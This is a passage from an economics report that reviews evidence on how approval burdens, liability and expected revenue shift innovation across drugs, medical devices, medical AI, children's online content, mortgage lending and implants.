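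Policy & Medicine reported in 2011 that FDA regulations had doubled review time and quadrupled trial size for diabetes therapies. *GLP-1RAs in type 2 diabetes* explains that the trials also had to enrol high-risk patients, such as those with heart disease, and include at least two years of cardiovascular safety data. This was a heavy burden on a drug that merely copied an existing one.

The best estimate of how companies reacted comes from a difference-in-differences analysis. Researchers compared the change in trials of diabetes drugs, which the guidance affected, with the change in trials of drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions, which it did not. After the guidance, the rate at which diabetes drugs entered phase II trials, the mid-sized trials that first test whether a drug works, fell by 31% relative to the other drugs. The researchers found no relative change in the smaller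 phase I trials or the larger phase III trials.

That 31% may overstate the loss if some companies switched from diabetes to the comparison group. If each group started with 100 projects and 15 moved from diabetes to the comparison group, diabetes would have lost 15% of its projects, but comparing 85 with 115 would give a loss of 26%. This method counts each redirected project twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Researchers therefore can't distinguish redirection from shrinkage unless they also follow the companies or use a comparison group that the companies couldn't have moved into.

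The evidence of a shift within diabetes is better. Of the drugs that remained, 72% worked through a new biological mechanism, compared with 49% before the guidance. In the trade press soon after the guidance, McCaughan described a "buyer's market" in which large companies had lost interest in imitative pills, while some developers turned to injectable drugs they considered more valuable. The guidance therefore seems to have discouraged imitative drugs more than original ones, although the drugs that entered phase III trials were no better than before at lowering blood sugar.

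The trials were meant to detect harm, but several found a benefit, which few companies had expected. In 2015, a trial found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths among patients taking empagliflozin, a pill that makes the kidneys excrete sugar, than among patients taking a placebo. A year later, a trial of the injectable drug liraglutide found 13% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes (Regier, Venkat and Close, *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*), so these benefits were very valuable to patients and manufacturers. The FDA added a cardiovascular benefit to the approved uses of empagliflozin in 2016 and of liraglutide in 2017.

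This is about as close as medicine comes to the Porter hypothesis, since a costly test made some products more valuable by revealing benefits their makers had not known about. Only drugs that turned out to protect the heart gained in this way, and the makers of the others paid for large trials that mainly confirmed their drugs did no harm. Opinion on the guidance was therefore divided. BioCentury's *CVOT damage in diabetes* concluded that development had slowed. Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018) recalled the "dire warnings" of 2008 and reported that an advisory committee now agreed almost unanimously that the guidance had been positive. But the same committee voted only 10 to 9 to keep requiring proof for every drug, and AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials, but Many See Changes* reports that members on both sides wanted the guidance adjusted. *FDA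 Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reports that by March 2020 none of the trials had identified an increased risk, and that the FDA proposed replacing the old requirement with a broader safety assessment.

### Uncertainty: the first device of its kind

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device has no earlier application to copy, and the FDA has no settled view of what evidence to ask for. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured the resulting delay by comparing the first device approved in each category with the first follow-on product, using approvals from 1977 to 2007. Pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer, and Stern estimates the cost of this delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that early movers were approved faster.

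Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was, which gives little support to the idea that delays come from the time needed to understand novel technology. They seem to come from applicants not knowing which studies to run and how to present them. After the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain for nine kinds of device, approval times for subsequent entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Nine is a small sample, and the FDA may tend to write guidance once it has become comfortable with a device, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway.

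Small companies were less willing to be the first to enter a device category. The share of financially constrained firms was between 25% and 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small companies seem to have shifted from opening new categories to copying other companies' devices. But Stern observed only approved devices, not abandoned projects, so some companies that would have been pioneers may have built nothing.

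A similar problem affects medical software in Europe. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction to software makers and identifies lack of knowledge about the rules as an obstacle to entry, especially for startups. Certification is also slow. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a median of about 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices, based on an industry survey with self-selected respondents. A substantial part of that time is spent on checks before the review starts and on issuing the certificate after it ends. Regulators could shorten those stages without testing devices less thoroughly.

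### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied the reverse case, in which the FDA made approval easier for some kinds of device and left the rules for others unchanged. Of the agency's three device classes, Class III generally needs premarket approval, Class II usually takes the 510(k) route, and most Class I devices need no review. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare reclassified devices with three other groups: devices with similar histories, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

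| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by 140% or more in the main analysis | Up 62%, not statistically significant in the preferred version |
| Entry by new firms | Up 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% in patent data |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | Mixed results; hospitalizations rose in several versions | Hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

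The entry figure for Class III devices looks more dramatic than it is because so few firms had entered before. Each category went from less than one new firm a decade to about five. But the variation across firms is consistent with approval itself having been the obstacle. New applications rose by roughly 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most.

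The Class III results come from only 12 kinds of device, including soft contact lenses, spinal implants and digital mammography systems. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the ones the FDA chose to downgrade had very different profiles from the rest. Some findings also changed between drafts. Rogers's 2023 summary, also called *Regulating the Innovators*, used claims from one university hospital system and found that procedure prices fell by 40% after the move from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version, which uses a national insurance database, finds that prices barely change after that move and fall only after the move to Class I. The increase in patents and entry changed much less between drafts.

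The safety results need the most careful interpretation. According to the 2025 abstract, severe adverse events "do not increase". But in one robustness check, hospitalizations for devices moved from Class III to Class II rose significantly relative to all three comparison groups. The increase was about three a year for each kind of device, from a baseline of one every four years. This may be because more people were using the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the 12 to data on medical procedures, too few to adjust for use.

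Injuries fell after the move to Class I, which Rogers attributes largely to greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II devices considerable protection in court, which they lost when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other kinds of device to Class I, but their legal exposure hardly changed. Injuries didn't change either, though more new firms appeared in the patent data.

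Fiedler raised a serious objection to an earlier draft of these safety results. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the devices moved to Class I, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. Rogers has since shown that reports from other sources also fell, and that recalls of the reclassified devices declined about seven years later. The reporting change is therefore a less likely explanation, but the baseline was only about one hospitalization every seven years for each kind of device.

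Testing before sale also helps doctors and patients learn how good a device is, a benefit that injury counts leave out. A hospital that can't tell good devices from bad ones may buy fewer of both. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used differences between American and European device rules to study this learning. In their model, American requirements were close to the best balance between learning and delay, while Europe, which required less testing at the time, would have gained from more.

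Rogers also checked whether inventors had moved to devices with newly relaxed rules from similar devices, which would have reduced patents on the similar ones. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents on similar devices fell by an estimated 2.4 a year for each kind of device, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than five to a small rise, so some diversion is possible. Rogers suggests that there was little because many inventors are practising doctors who work on devices in their own specialty. A spinal surgeon, for example, is unlikely to switch to inventing contact lenses because the rules for spinal implants are too strict.

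The medical evidence gives good reason to think that approval burdens reduce the number of products in the regulated field, and some reason to think that companies respond by choosing easier products within it. None of these studies tracked whether money moved from medicine into unregulated consumer products. Redirection may be stronger in AI than in any of these cases, because software engineers can change fields more easily than surgeons.

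### Why so many AI devices read scans

Medical AI is heavily concentrated in radiology, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the about 1,250 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in July 2025. Nearly all the entries had come through the 510(k) route. The list counts authorizations, so it is a poor guide to how much companies have invested. Large scanner manufacturers have dozens of entries each, many for software that sharpens images inside their own machines, while a startup may have spent years on a single product.

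The 510(k) route could produce this concentration without anyone intending it. A company has to compare its product with an earlier device, so each clearance makes the next similar product easier to clear. In 2018, the FDA authorized Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a brain scan, through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. Makers of other software for flagging urgent scans could then use it for comparison. In 2020, the agency also moved several kinds of software that mark suspicious areas on images from Class III to Class II, the change that preceded a surge of new products in Rogers's data. Stern's results suggest that small companies in particular would rather use an established regulatory route than pioneer one in another specialty.

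But AI devices have also clustered in radiology in Europe, which has no equivalent of clearance by similarity. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found that radiology accounted for more than half of the AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020 in both the United States and Europe. For decades, American cardiology companies have been able to point to earlier software for reading electrocardiograms, yet cardiology has far fewer entries on the FDA's list than radiology. Clearance by similarity probably speeds up later products of a kind without determining which specialty attracts the first.

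The supply of data explains more. Hospitals have stored scans digitally in a common format for many years, and each scan usually comes with a radiologist's written report, which developers can use to label the scan for training. Pathologists still examine much of their tissue on glass slides, which have to be digitized before a model can be trained on them. This difference would favour radiology under almost any approval system.

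Payment seems to matter less for developers' choice of specialty, although it strongly affects whether a product earns money. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, generally pays for a scan but not separately for software that helps to read it. Viz.ai's stroke product was an early exception, with a temporary extra payment from 2020. Hospitals may buy radiology software without separate payment because it saves their specialists time. Eye care is still a small part of the list, even though the FDA authorized the first system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 2018 and doctors have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021. If payment determined the choice of specialty, eye care should have attracted more developers. These comparisons are crude because the specialties differ in many other ways, but they suggest that data is the main cause and similarity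 a secondary one.

Approval still affects how much medical AI companies build. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device companies that put the average cost of bringing a product through the 510(k) route at $24 million and the delay at ten months. At the rate Budish and colleagues found for cancer drugs, a ten-month delay would reduce research by 6% to 19%. The loss may be larger for AI software, which becomes obsolete faster than drugs do.

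Rogers's safety findings offer little support for lifting these requirements now. Rogers found that relaxing the rules tended to reduce the share of serious injuries among reported problems only after devices had been on the market for about 30 years, for moves from Class III to Class II, or about 63 years, for moves from Class II to Class I. By then, engineers and regulators know how a device fails. Software built on recent AI models is much newer, and its makers can change it far more often than they could change a contact lens.

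## Expected revenue as a steering force: evidence from drug policy

Delay, cost and uncertainty discourage a company because they lower what it expects to earn. Governments and insurers can raise those expected earnings by paying more for a product or by keeping its competitors out for longer. How much this can offset a strict rule depends on how much more research companies do when they expect higher sales. Economists have studied this relationship closely for drugs.

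### How closely research follows sales

Comparing sales with research would be misleading because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They calculated how much people of each age spent on 33 categories of drug in the late 1990s. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they then calculated how each category's potential market had changed since 1970 as age groups grew, shrank or became richer. For example, when the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for drugs that young people use.

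When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. The result was similar for drugs with a new active ingredient. The number of these drugs seemed to respond most to market size five years later, which suggests that companies planned ahead.

The four-to-one response looks implausibly strong largely because of how Acemoglu and Linn measured the market. Their measure of the potential market reflects only changes in population and income. In the categories that gained from ageing, use per person rose too, so each 1% of growth in the potential market came with about 4% growth in actual use. Measured against actual sales, the response is therefore roughly one to one. The four-to-one estimate also depends heavily on one category, antibiotics. Without it, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7 and is no longer statistically significant.

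Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015). They estimated lifetime revenues from drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and used population, deaths and national income to isolate the part of revenue that new drugs had not created. A 1% rise in expected revenue increased the number of new drugs by 0.23%. On average, each additional drug required an extra $2.5 billion in lifetime revenue, or about $200 million a year for 20 years.

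Dubois and colleagues contrast their 0.23 with the earlier figure of 4, but this overstates the disagreement because only the 0.23 is based on actual revenue. A fairer comparison is with about 1. Dubois and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. Each additional drug pushes down its competitors' prices, so the market has to grow by more to support the next one, and companies may have used up the easier discoveries. Their data also include countries where drug makers probably earn lower margins than in the United States. No one has established how much each factor contributes. Different definitions of a new drug don't explain the gap, since Acemoglu and Linn's estimate hardly changes when they count only new active ingredients.

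The elasticity of new products with respect to expected revenue determines how much extra revenue would offset a regulatory burden. Suppose a rule reduces the number of new products in a field by 20%. To restore the old number, expected revenue has to rise by 25% if the elasticity is 1, but by about 160% if it is 0.23. AI products may be closer to the higher elasticity, because they cost far less to develop than drugs and developers have probably not run out of easy ideas. But competition can push software prices down quickly, which would lower the elasticity.

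Acemoglu and Linn's main estimate also mainly reflects which drugs companies develop, rather than how many. When they remove the controls for each period, so that the estimate also captures changes in the total number of drugs, the response falls from about 4 to 0.22. They caution that other changes over time account for part of the drop. But if the lower figure is roughly right, a growing market for one kind of drug draws much of its research away from other kinds.

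### Vaccines: more trials, but no clear rise in basic research

Policy can change expected revenue much faster than ageing does. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three American decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986, Congress created a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. Officials made these decisions to get existing vaccines to more people, not in response to a wave of new research.

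Before these decisions, companies started about 0.5 new vaccine trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards, they started about 1.2 more a year than the trend for unaffected diseases would predict. Approvals of new vaccines also rose once a policy had been in place for seven years. But for each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies spent only about 6 cents more a year on development. Finkelstein suggests this may be because they had few candidates that were easy and cheap to put into trials.

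She found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, the earlier stages of research. The estimates were positive but imprecise, and the data on animal tests were poor, so she could have missed a modest effect. More than half of the additional human trials tested combination vaccines, which are a smaller technical step than a new vaccine against a single disease. Higher revenue therefore seems to have encouraged trials of products that were already within reach. This limit may matter less in AI, because a medical developer can build on general-purpose models that other customers help pay for.

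Finkelstein also looked for signs that the new trials had displaced work on other vaccines, and found none. Trials for unaffected diseases kept rising, with no break when the policies began. She argues that drug companies had enough capital to add trials without cancelling others, much like the car companies in Popp and Newell's energy study. Scale may explain the contrast with Acemoglu and Linn. The flu decision added about $98 million a year to the expected market, which a large drug company could pursue without changing its other research plans.

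### The Orphan Drug Act

Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to steer research toward rare diseases. Companies had brought only ten drugs for such diseases to the US market in the previous decade. Since an amendment in 1984, the Act has covered any disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. It gave companies a tax credit worth half the cost of their clinical trials, though Congress has since reduced the credit to a quarter. It also gave them seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the FDA approved 564 orphan drugs between 1983 and 2019.

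*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared rare diseases with uncommon diseases that affected too many people to qualify, to estimate the Act's effect. The Act increased new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by an estimated 68%. The effect was strongest in the first three years and then fell by more than half. It lasted for diseases closer to the 200,000-person limit but largely faded for the rarest ones, probably because companies had begun by testing drugs they had previously shelved as unprofitable.

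Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, attributes the difference to the form of the incentive. A tax credit makes development cheaper but adds nothing to the revenue from each sale, so it has less effect where there are few patients. Help with compliance costs would likewise do less to encourage development of an AI tool that few hospitals need.

Yin acknowledges that the estimate would be too high if companies moved money between the two groups. The same caveat applies to the diabetes trials after the FDA's 2008 guidance.

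Companies also found ways to make common diseases count as rare. In the 1980s and 1990s they started more trials for "new" rare diseases that were subdivisions of established ones. Some of these subdivisions made medical sense, since a drug may work only for certain patients. But companies seldom subdivided diseases that already qualified as rare, and did so much more often when a disease was slightly too common to qualify. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than would be expected from the small groups of patients they were approved for.

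Yin estimates that artificial subdivision accounted for about 25% of the trials the Act generated. In at least 10% of them, companies had relabelled a trial they would have run anyway. This wasted a substantial amount of public money, but about three-quarters of the increase was still the kind of research Congress wanted.

### Pills and biologics under the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs, and it allows this sooner for pills than for biologics. Medicare can select a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, seven years after approval, and the negotiated price applies from about the ninth year. Biologics, which are large molecules made in living cells and usually injected, have eleven years before selection and about thirteen before the negotiated price applies. Kesselheim (2025), a Harvard professor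 of medicine, told a congressional committee that negotiation had cut the prices of the first ten drugs by 39% to 57%.

This closely parallels uneven AI rules, because the same companies can often develop either kind of drug. In late 2022, the industry group PhRMA surveyed its members, and 63% said they expected to shift research away from small molecules, according to an opinion piece in DC Journal. The companies were lobbying against the Act at the time, so their answers need checking against what they did later.

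Much of the evidence for a shift also comes from the industry. Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, counted new company-funded cancer trials of approved drugs. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), which drug manufacturers fund. After the Act, the number of new trials per month fell by 45.3% for small molecules and 32.5% for biologics. With ten more months of data, NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) reported falls of 40.7% and 36.3%, which narrowed the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 4.

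NPC still reports an extra loss of 3.4 small-molecule trials a month, but this is partly because there were more of these trials to begin with. The published figures imply about 24 small-molecule and 17 biologic trials a month before the Act. If both had fallen by 36.3%, small molecules would still have lost about 2.4 more trials a month than biologics. Only the remaining one trial a month comes from a steeper percentage fall in small-molecule trials.

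The overall decline is even harder to attribute to the Act. Across all diseases, company-funded trials of approved drugs fell by 36.6%. Government-funded trials also fell, by 28.3%, although NPC found no significant break in that trend when the Act passed. NPC also counted only trials of drugs approved by March 2026, which lowers the recent numbers because drugs tested recently have had less time to win approval. The count excludes, for example, a 2024 trial of a drug that wins approval in 2029.

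Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025) studied funding for smaller companies with drugs in early trials in *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*. Most of the team works for Vital Transformation, a consultancy that has studied the Act for the drug industry. Investment in small molecules fell by 68% from its peak before the Act, to $640 million, while investment in biologics reached $6.5 billion in 2024. However, three deals of more than $1 billion each explain the increase in biologics, and the typical investment in a biologic became smaller. A more persuasive finding is that small-molecule investments shrank more for diseases that mainly affect older people, whose drugs Medicare pays for. The same test was inconclusive for biologics.

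Studies of the industry as a whole found little damage. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act*, from Bentley University, reports that research spending, biotech investment and drug licensing were all higher in the six quarters after the Act than in the six before. A study published in January 2026 by So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and two coauthors found that the total number of clinical trials worldwide had stayed stable. According to NPC's account, it also found that companies with drugs subject to negotiation had started fewer trials.

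The evidence so far supports at most a modest shift from pills to biologics. Stable totals could hide a larger shift, but if companies had moved much of their cancer research to biologics, biologic trials should have held up well. Instead, they fell almost as much as small-molecule trials. The evidence is also early, since drugs that companies choose today may take more than a decade to reach patients.

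In July 2025, Congress changed part of the law. The original Act exempted an orphan drug from negotiation only if it treated a single rare disease, which gave its maker a reason not to test it against a second. The amended law also exempts drugs for several rare diseases. Kesselheim had opposed this change, arguing that it would reduce savings without offering patients meaningful benefits. The shorter period for pills still applied when NPC published its update in June 2026, although an executive order in April 2025 had directed the health department to propose a legislative fix (Perry, Barbieri and Fleisher, 2025, *Access Deferred Is Access Denied*).

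A drug company can cut its prices without losing revenue if it sells to enough additional patients. China's government negotiates large price cuts on drugs and in return adds them to public insurance, so many more patients can afford them. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that this policy increased the number of trials by 0.56 per disease per year compared with vaccines, which the policy did not affect. The increase was largest for more novel drugs.

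### When an insurer pays for AI

For an AI developer, too, insurance coverage may be worth more than a high price. HeartFlow sells software that uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The FDA authorized the software in 2014, Medicare began to pay hospitals separately for the analysis in 2018, and the software received a permanent billing code in January 2024. Medicare now pays about $1,000 per analysis. In its 2025 filing to go public, HeartFlow reported 2024 revenue of $125.8 million, up 44% from 2023, and a net loss of $96.4 million.

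Payment on that scale could change the choice between the two products in the worked example. With all three regulatory burdens, the medical tool needed a yearly margin of about $74 million instead of $30 million to overtake the companion app. At $1,000 each, and ignoring running costs, 44,000 more analyses a year would cover the $44 million difference. A companion app that charged $10 a month would need about 367,000 more year-round subscribers to bring in the same amount. In practice, the developer would receive somewhat less per analysis, because Medicare pays the hospital, which then pays the developer.

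HeartFlow is an unusually favourable case. Its software provides a measurement that doctors might otherwise need an invasive test to obtain, whereas most AI in radiology helps with scans that hospitals already get paid to read. Even so, HeartFlow waited more than nine years after FDA authorization for a permanent billing code. The wait may be getting shorter. Software that measures plaque in the same arteries received its permanent code in January 2026, a little over three years after the FDA cleared HeartFlow's version. HeartFlow began developing its first product long before it knew that Medicare would pay. Its revenue shows how large a regulated AI business can become, but is weak evidence about whether payment draws developers away from consumer apps.

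Banks, and hospitals buying software that no insurer covers, can also make a regulated market attractive. A bank that has validated a vendor's model has a reason to renew the contract, because replacing the model would mean repeating much of the work. The checks that delay a startup's first sale can therefore protect its later revenue from competitors. By contrast, a companion app's subscribers can cancel and try another app the same day. This protection mainly benefits vendors that already have customers, since a new company must pay for months of security reviews and trials before its first contract.

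## Rules that cover only part of a market: evidence from online content, lending and implants

Pills and biologics fall under different pricing rules, but both need FDA approval. Uneven AI rules create a wider regulatory gap between products, closer to the gap in a few other markets where a restriction applied to only some products. Those markets offer the best chance of observing redirection toward less restricted products, provided researchers measured both groups.

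### Children's videos on YouTube

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting personal information without a parent's consent. In September 2019, YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that YouTube had broken this law. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on videos made for children and switched off features such as playlists and alerts about new uploads for those videos. Other videos kept the personalised ads and the features. One creator of children's videos gave researchers data showing that the price of its ads fell by 73%.

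In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed 5,066 popular American channels from mid-2018 to the end of 2020. Before the settlement, 697 made only children's videos and 597 made both children's and other videos. The remaining 3,772 made no children's videos and served as the comparison group. Relative to that group, uploads fell by 18% on the children's channels and 16% on the mixed ones.

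In 2020, 36% of the mixed channels made no children's videos, while only 2% of the pure children's channels switched completely to other content. That year, 17.5% of the pure channels uploaded nothing, compared with about 5% of the rest. This fits the low diversion ratio expected of specialists.

The 36% is a smaller movement than it sounds, because many mixed channels had made few children's videos to begin with. The study's averages allow a rough estimate of the diversion ratio. Suppose a mixed channel used to upload 100 videos, 32 of them for children. Total uploads fell by 15.6% and the children's share fell by 9.5 percentage points, which leaves about 84 videos, 19 for children and 65 for everyone else. The channel has dropped 13 children's videos and added no others in their place, so the diversion ratio is zero.

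That may be too low, because uploads at mixed channels were already declining before the settlement. When Johnson and colleagues instead compared against the same kinds of channel a year earlier, the fall at mixed channels shrank to roughly 6%. The channel would then upload 94 videos, 21 for children and 73 for others. The five extra general videos would replace about 45% of the 11 lost children's videos.

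Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer studied the same settlement using 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary of that study, uploads fell by 9.6% and the children's share fell by 12.8 percentage points. Those figures imply a ratio between about 25% and 55%, depending on how much of the channels' output had been for children. But the sample leaves out channels that closed, which makes the ratio look higher than it was.

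Some of the apparent movement may also be relabelling. Creators mark their own videos as made for children or not, though YouTube's software can overrule them. A channel aimed at 12-year-olds could be aimed at 13-year-olds with few changes. The FTC later accused Disney of mislabelling child-directed videos, and Disney settled for $10 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*. Johnson and colleagues doubt that relabelling explains most of the fall in children's content, because so many children's channels closed and only 11% became mixed.

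Creators cut back surprisingly little given how far ad prices seem to have fallen. If a 73% fall was typical, an 18% drop in uploads implies an elasticity of only about 0.2, close to the lower estimate for drugs. Total revenue probably fell by less than ad prices, because some channels also sell merchandise or sponsorships, and the separate YouTube Kids app had never carried personalised ads. Creators also saved on quality by reusing more of their old material. In the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, the proportion of original content at children's channels fell by 9%.

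The estimates cover only channels that existed before the settlement, so they don't count new creators who chose a different audience from the start because of the reduced revenue. That first choice may matter most for AI startups. Among children's channels, the smallest quarter cut uploads by 24%, compared with 11% for the largest quarter.

### Targeted ads in children's games

In 2019, Google similarly banned targeted advertising in children's games on its Android app store. *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) used the ban as a natural experiment and found that developers invested less in the affected games. The range of apps also shrank, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), where both researchers work. Platform Papers' *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising*, a blog post based on the study, warns that a wider ban would hurt startups in particular.

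These findings concern the games that lost the ads. They don't show whether developers put the effort they saved into games for adults, so they are better evidence of a decline than of redirection. In another study, Hui and colleagues found that developers of children's apps raised their prices after the ban. A developer that loses one source of revenue can therefore look for another before it changes products. According to TUM, Kircher advises companies to find out which functions users would pay for.

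### Banks and their unregulated rivals

Mortgage lending provides the strongest evidence of redirection. A shadow bank is a lender that takes no deposits and so is exempt from many bank rules. Shadow banks made about 30% of new US mortgages in 2007 and about half in 2015. During those years, regulators required banks to hold more capital, and banks faced large lawsuits over loans made before the 2008 financial crisis. But online lending was also improving, so shadow banks might have gained customers even without the rule changes.

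Greg Buchak and three coauthors separated the two causes in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They first compared counties. Tighter capital requirements affected some banks more than others, and each bank does most of its lending in certain counties, so some counties were more exposed. In those counties, banks cut lending more than elsewhere, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. They found the same pattern for three other burdens on banks, including the lawsuits.

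County comparisons can show that regulation mattered, but not how much of the national growth it caused. Buchak and his coauthors therefore built a model in which borrowers choose among banks, online shadow banks and other shadow banks based on interest rates and convenience. They set the model's unknown quantities to reproduce each year's rates and market shares. Online lenders attracted borrowers despite charging around 0.15 percentage points more than other shadow banks, which suggests that borrowers valued the service. The researchers attributed banks' lost business to regulation when rates, funding costs and service couldn't explain it.

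They could then simulate the same period with one force held fixed. Holding the regulatory burden at its starting level shows how much shadow banks would have grown through technology alone, and holding technology fixed isolates the effect of regulation. Regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%. An earlier draft, described in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, put the split at up to 55% and 35%. The shares are approximate, especially because anything else that made banks retreat after the crisis could be counted as regulation.

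The 60% is not a diversion ratio, because shadow banks' market share can rise without any loans moving to them from banks. If banks made 70 loans and shadow banks 30, and regulation then led banks to cut back to 30, the shadow banks' share would rise from 30% to 50% even though they made no more loans than before. Regulation would explain all of that rise, but the diversion ratio would be zero. The county results do indicate movement, because shadow banks expanded where banks withdrew. They filled only part of the gap, so the ratio was between zero and 100%.

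Researchers could apply the same method to AI. They would need yearly figures for investment, prices and the number of companies in each use, and an estimate of how much improvements in models had raised the value of each product. They could then calculate how large the companion market would have become if medical and hiring rules had stayed as they were in, say, 2020. Controlling for technology would be much harder than it was for mortgages, because language models improved so quickly after 2022 that a small error in estimating their effect could be larger than the effect of any rule.

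The local comparison would also need to change. Mortgage lenders compete county by county, but an app maker in Colorado sells to the whole country, so comparing states would reveal little about what developers build. Comparing venture funds might work better. Some had put most of their money into medical and hiring tools before the rules tightened, while others had put in almost none. If the more exposed funds later moved further into consumer apps than the others did, that would be evidence that the rules redirected investment.

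Even a well-measured result for mortgages probably overstates how much AI development would shift to less regulated sectors. A family that can't borrow from a bank can get nearly the same loan from a shadow bank, so demand moves along with supply. In AI, only the money and engineers could move, because a hospital that can't buy a diagnostic tool has no use for a companion app.

Shadow banks also needed funding to expand. Online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In follow-up work, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in banks' capital requirements did. Consumer AI likewise depends on whether investors want to fund it, which may matter more than how strict the rules are in medicine. Seru (2019), a coauthor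 of that work, argues that any policy analysis has to cover banks and shadow banks together.

### Implants and the companies that supplied them

In medical implants, the restriction came from lawsuits and reached manufacturers through their suppliers. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

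DuPont's sensible response was to tell customers in January 1993 that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. These companies gave up very little by leaving, since implants brought in a tiny fraction of what they earned from cars, textiles and electronics.

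*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measures the effect on manufacturers by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants so that the results reflect the loss of supplies rather than patients' fear of the faulty products. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. American companies' patents fell more than those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting by the polymer suppliers didn't change significantly.

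It is harder to tell whether other kinds of device gained. Galasso and Luo first removed every company that held patents in both fields, since these companies could most easily have switched. The estimated fall became slightly smaller, which suggests that switching within companies explains at most 17% of the fall. They also checked whether patents on non-implant devices had risen relative to patents on drugs and found almost no difference.

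The second test would have missed even a complete redirection of patenting from implants to other devices. Implants made up about a tenth of the roughly 2,700 patent categories in the study, and each implant category lost about 0.56 patents a year, or about 150 a year in total. If all 150 had reappeared in other devices, each of the roughly 2,400 remaining categories would have gained only 0.06 patents a year, well within the test's margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction. The comparison of companies is more informative, but it can't detect engineers or investors who left an implant company for a different company.

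Because the other fields are large, the 36% figure is less vulnerable to the double counting that may have inflated the diabetes estimate. Even complete redirection would have raised the comparison group's average only slightly, leaving most of the measured fall.

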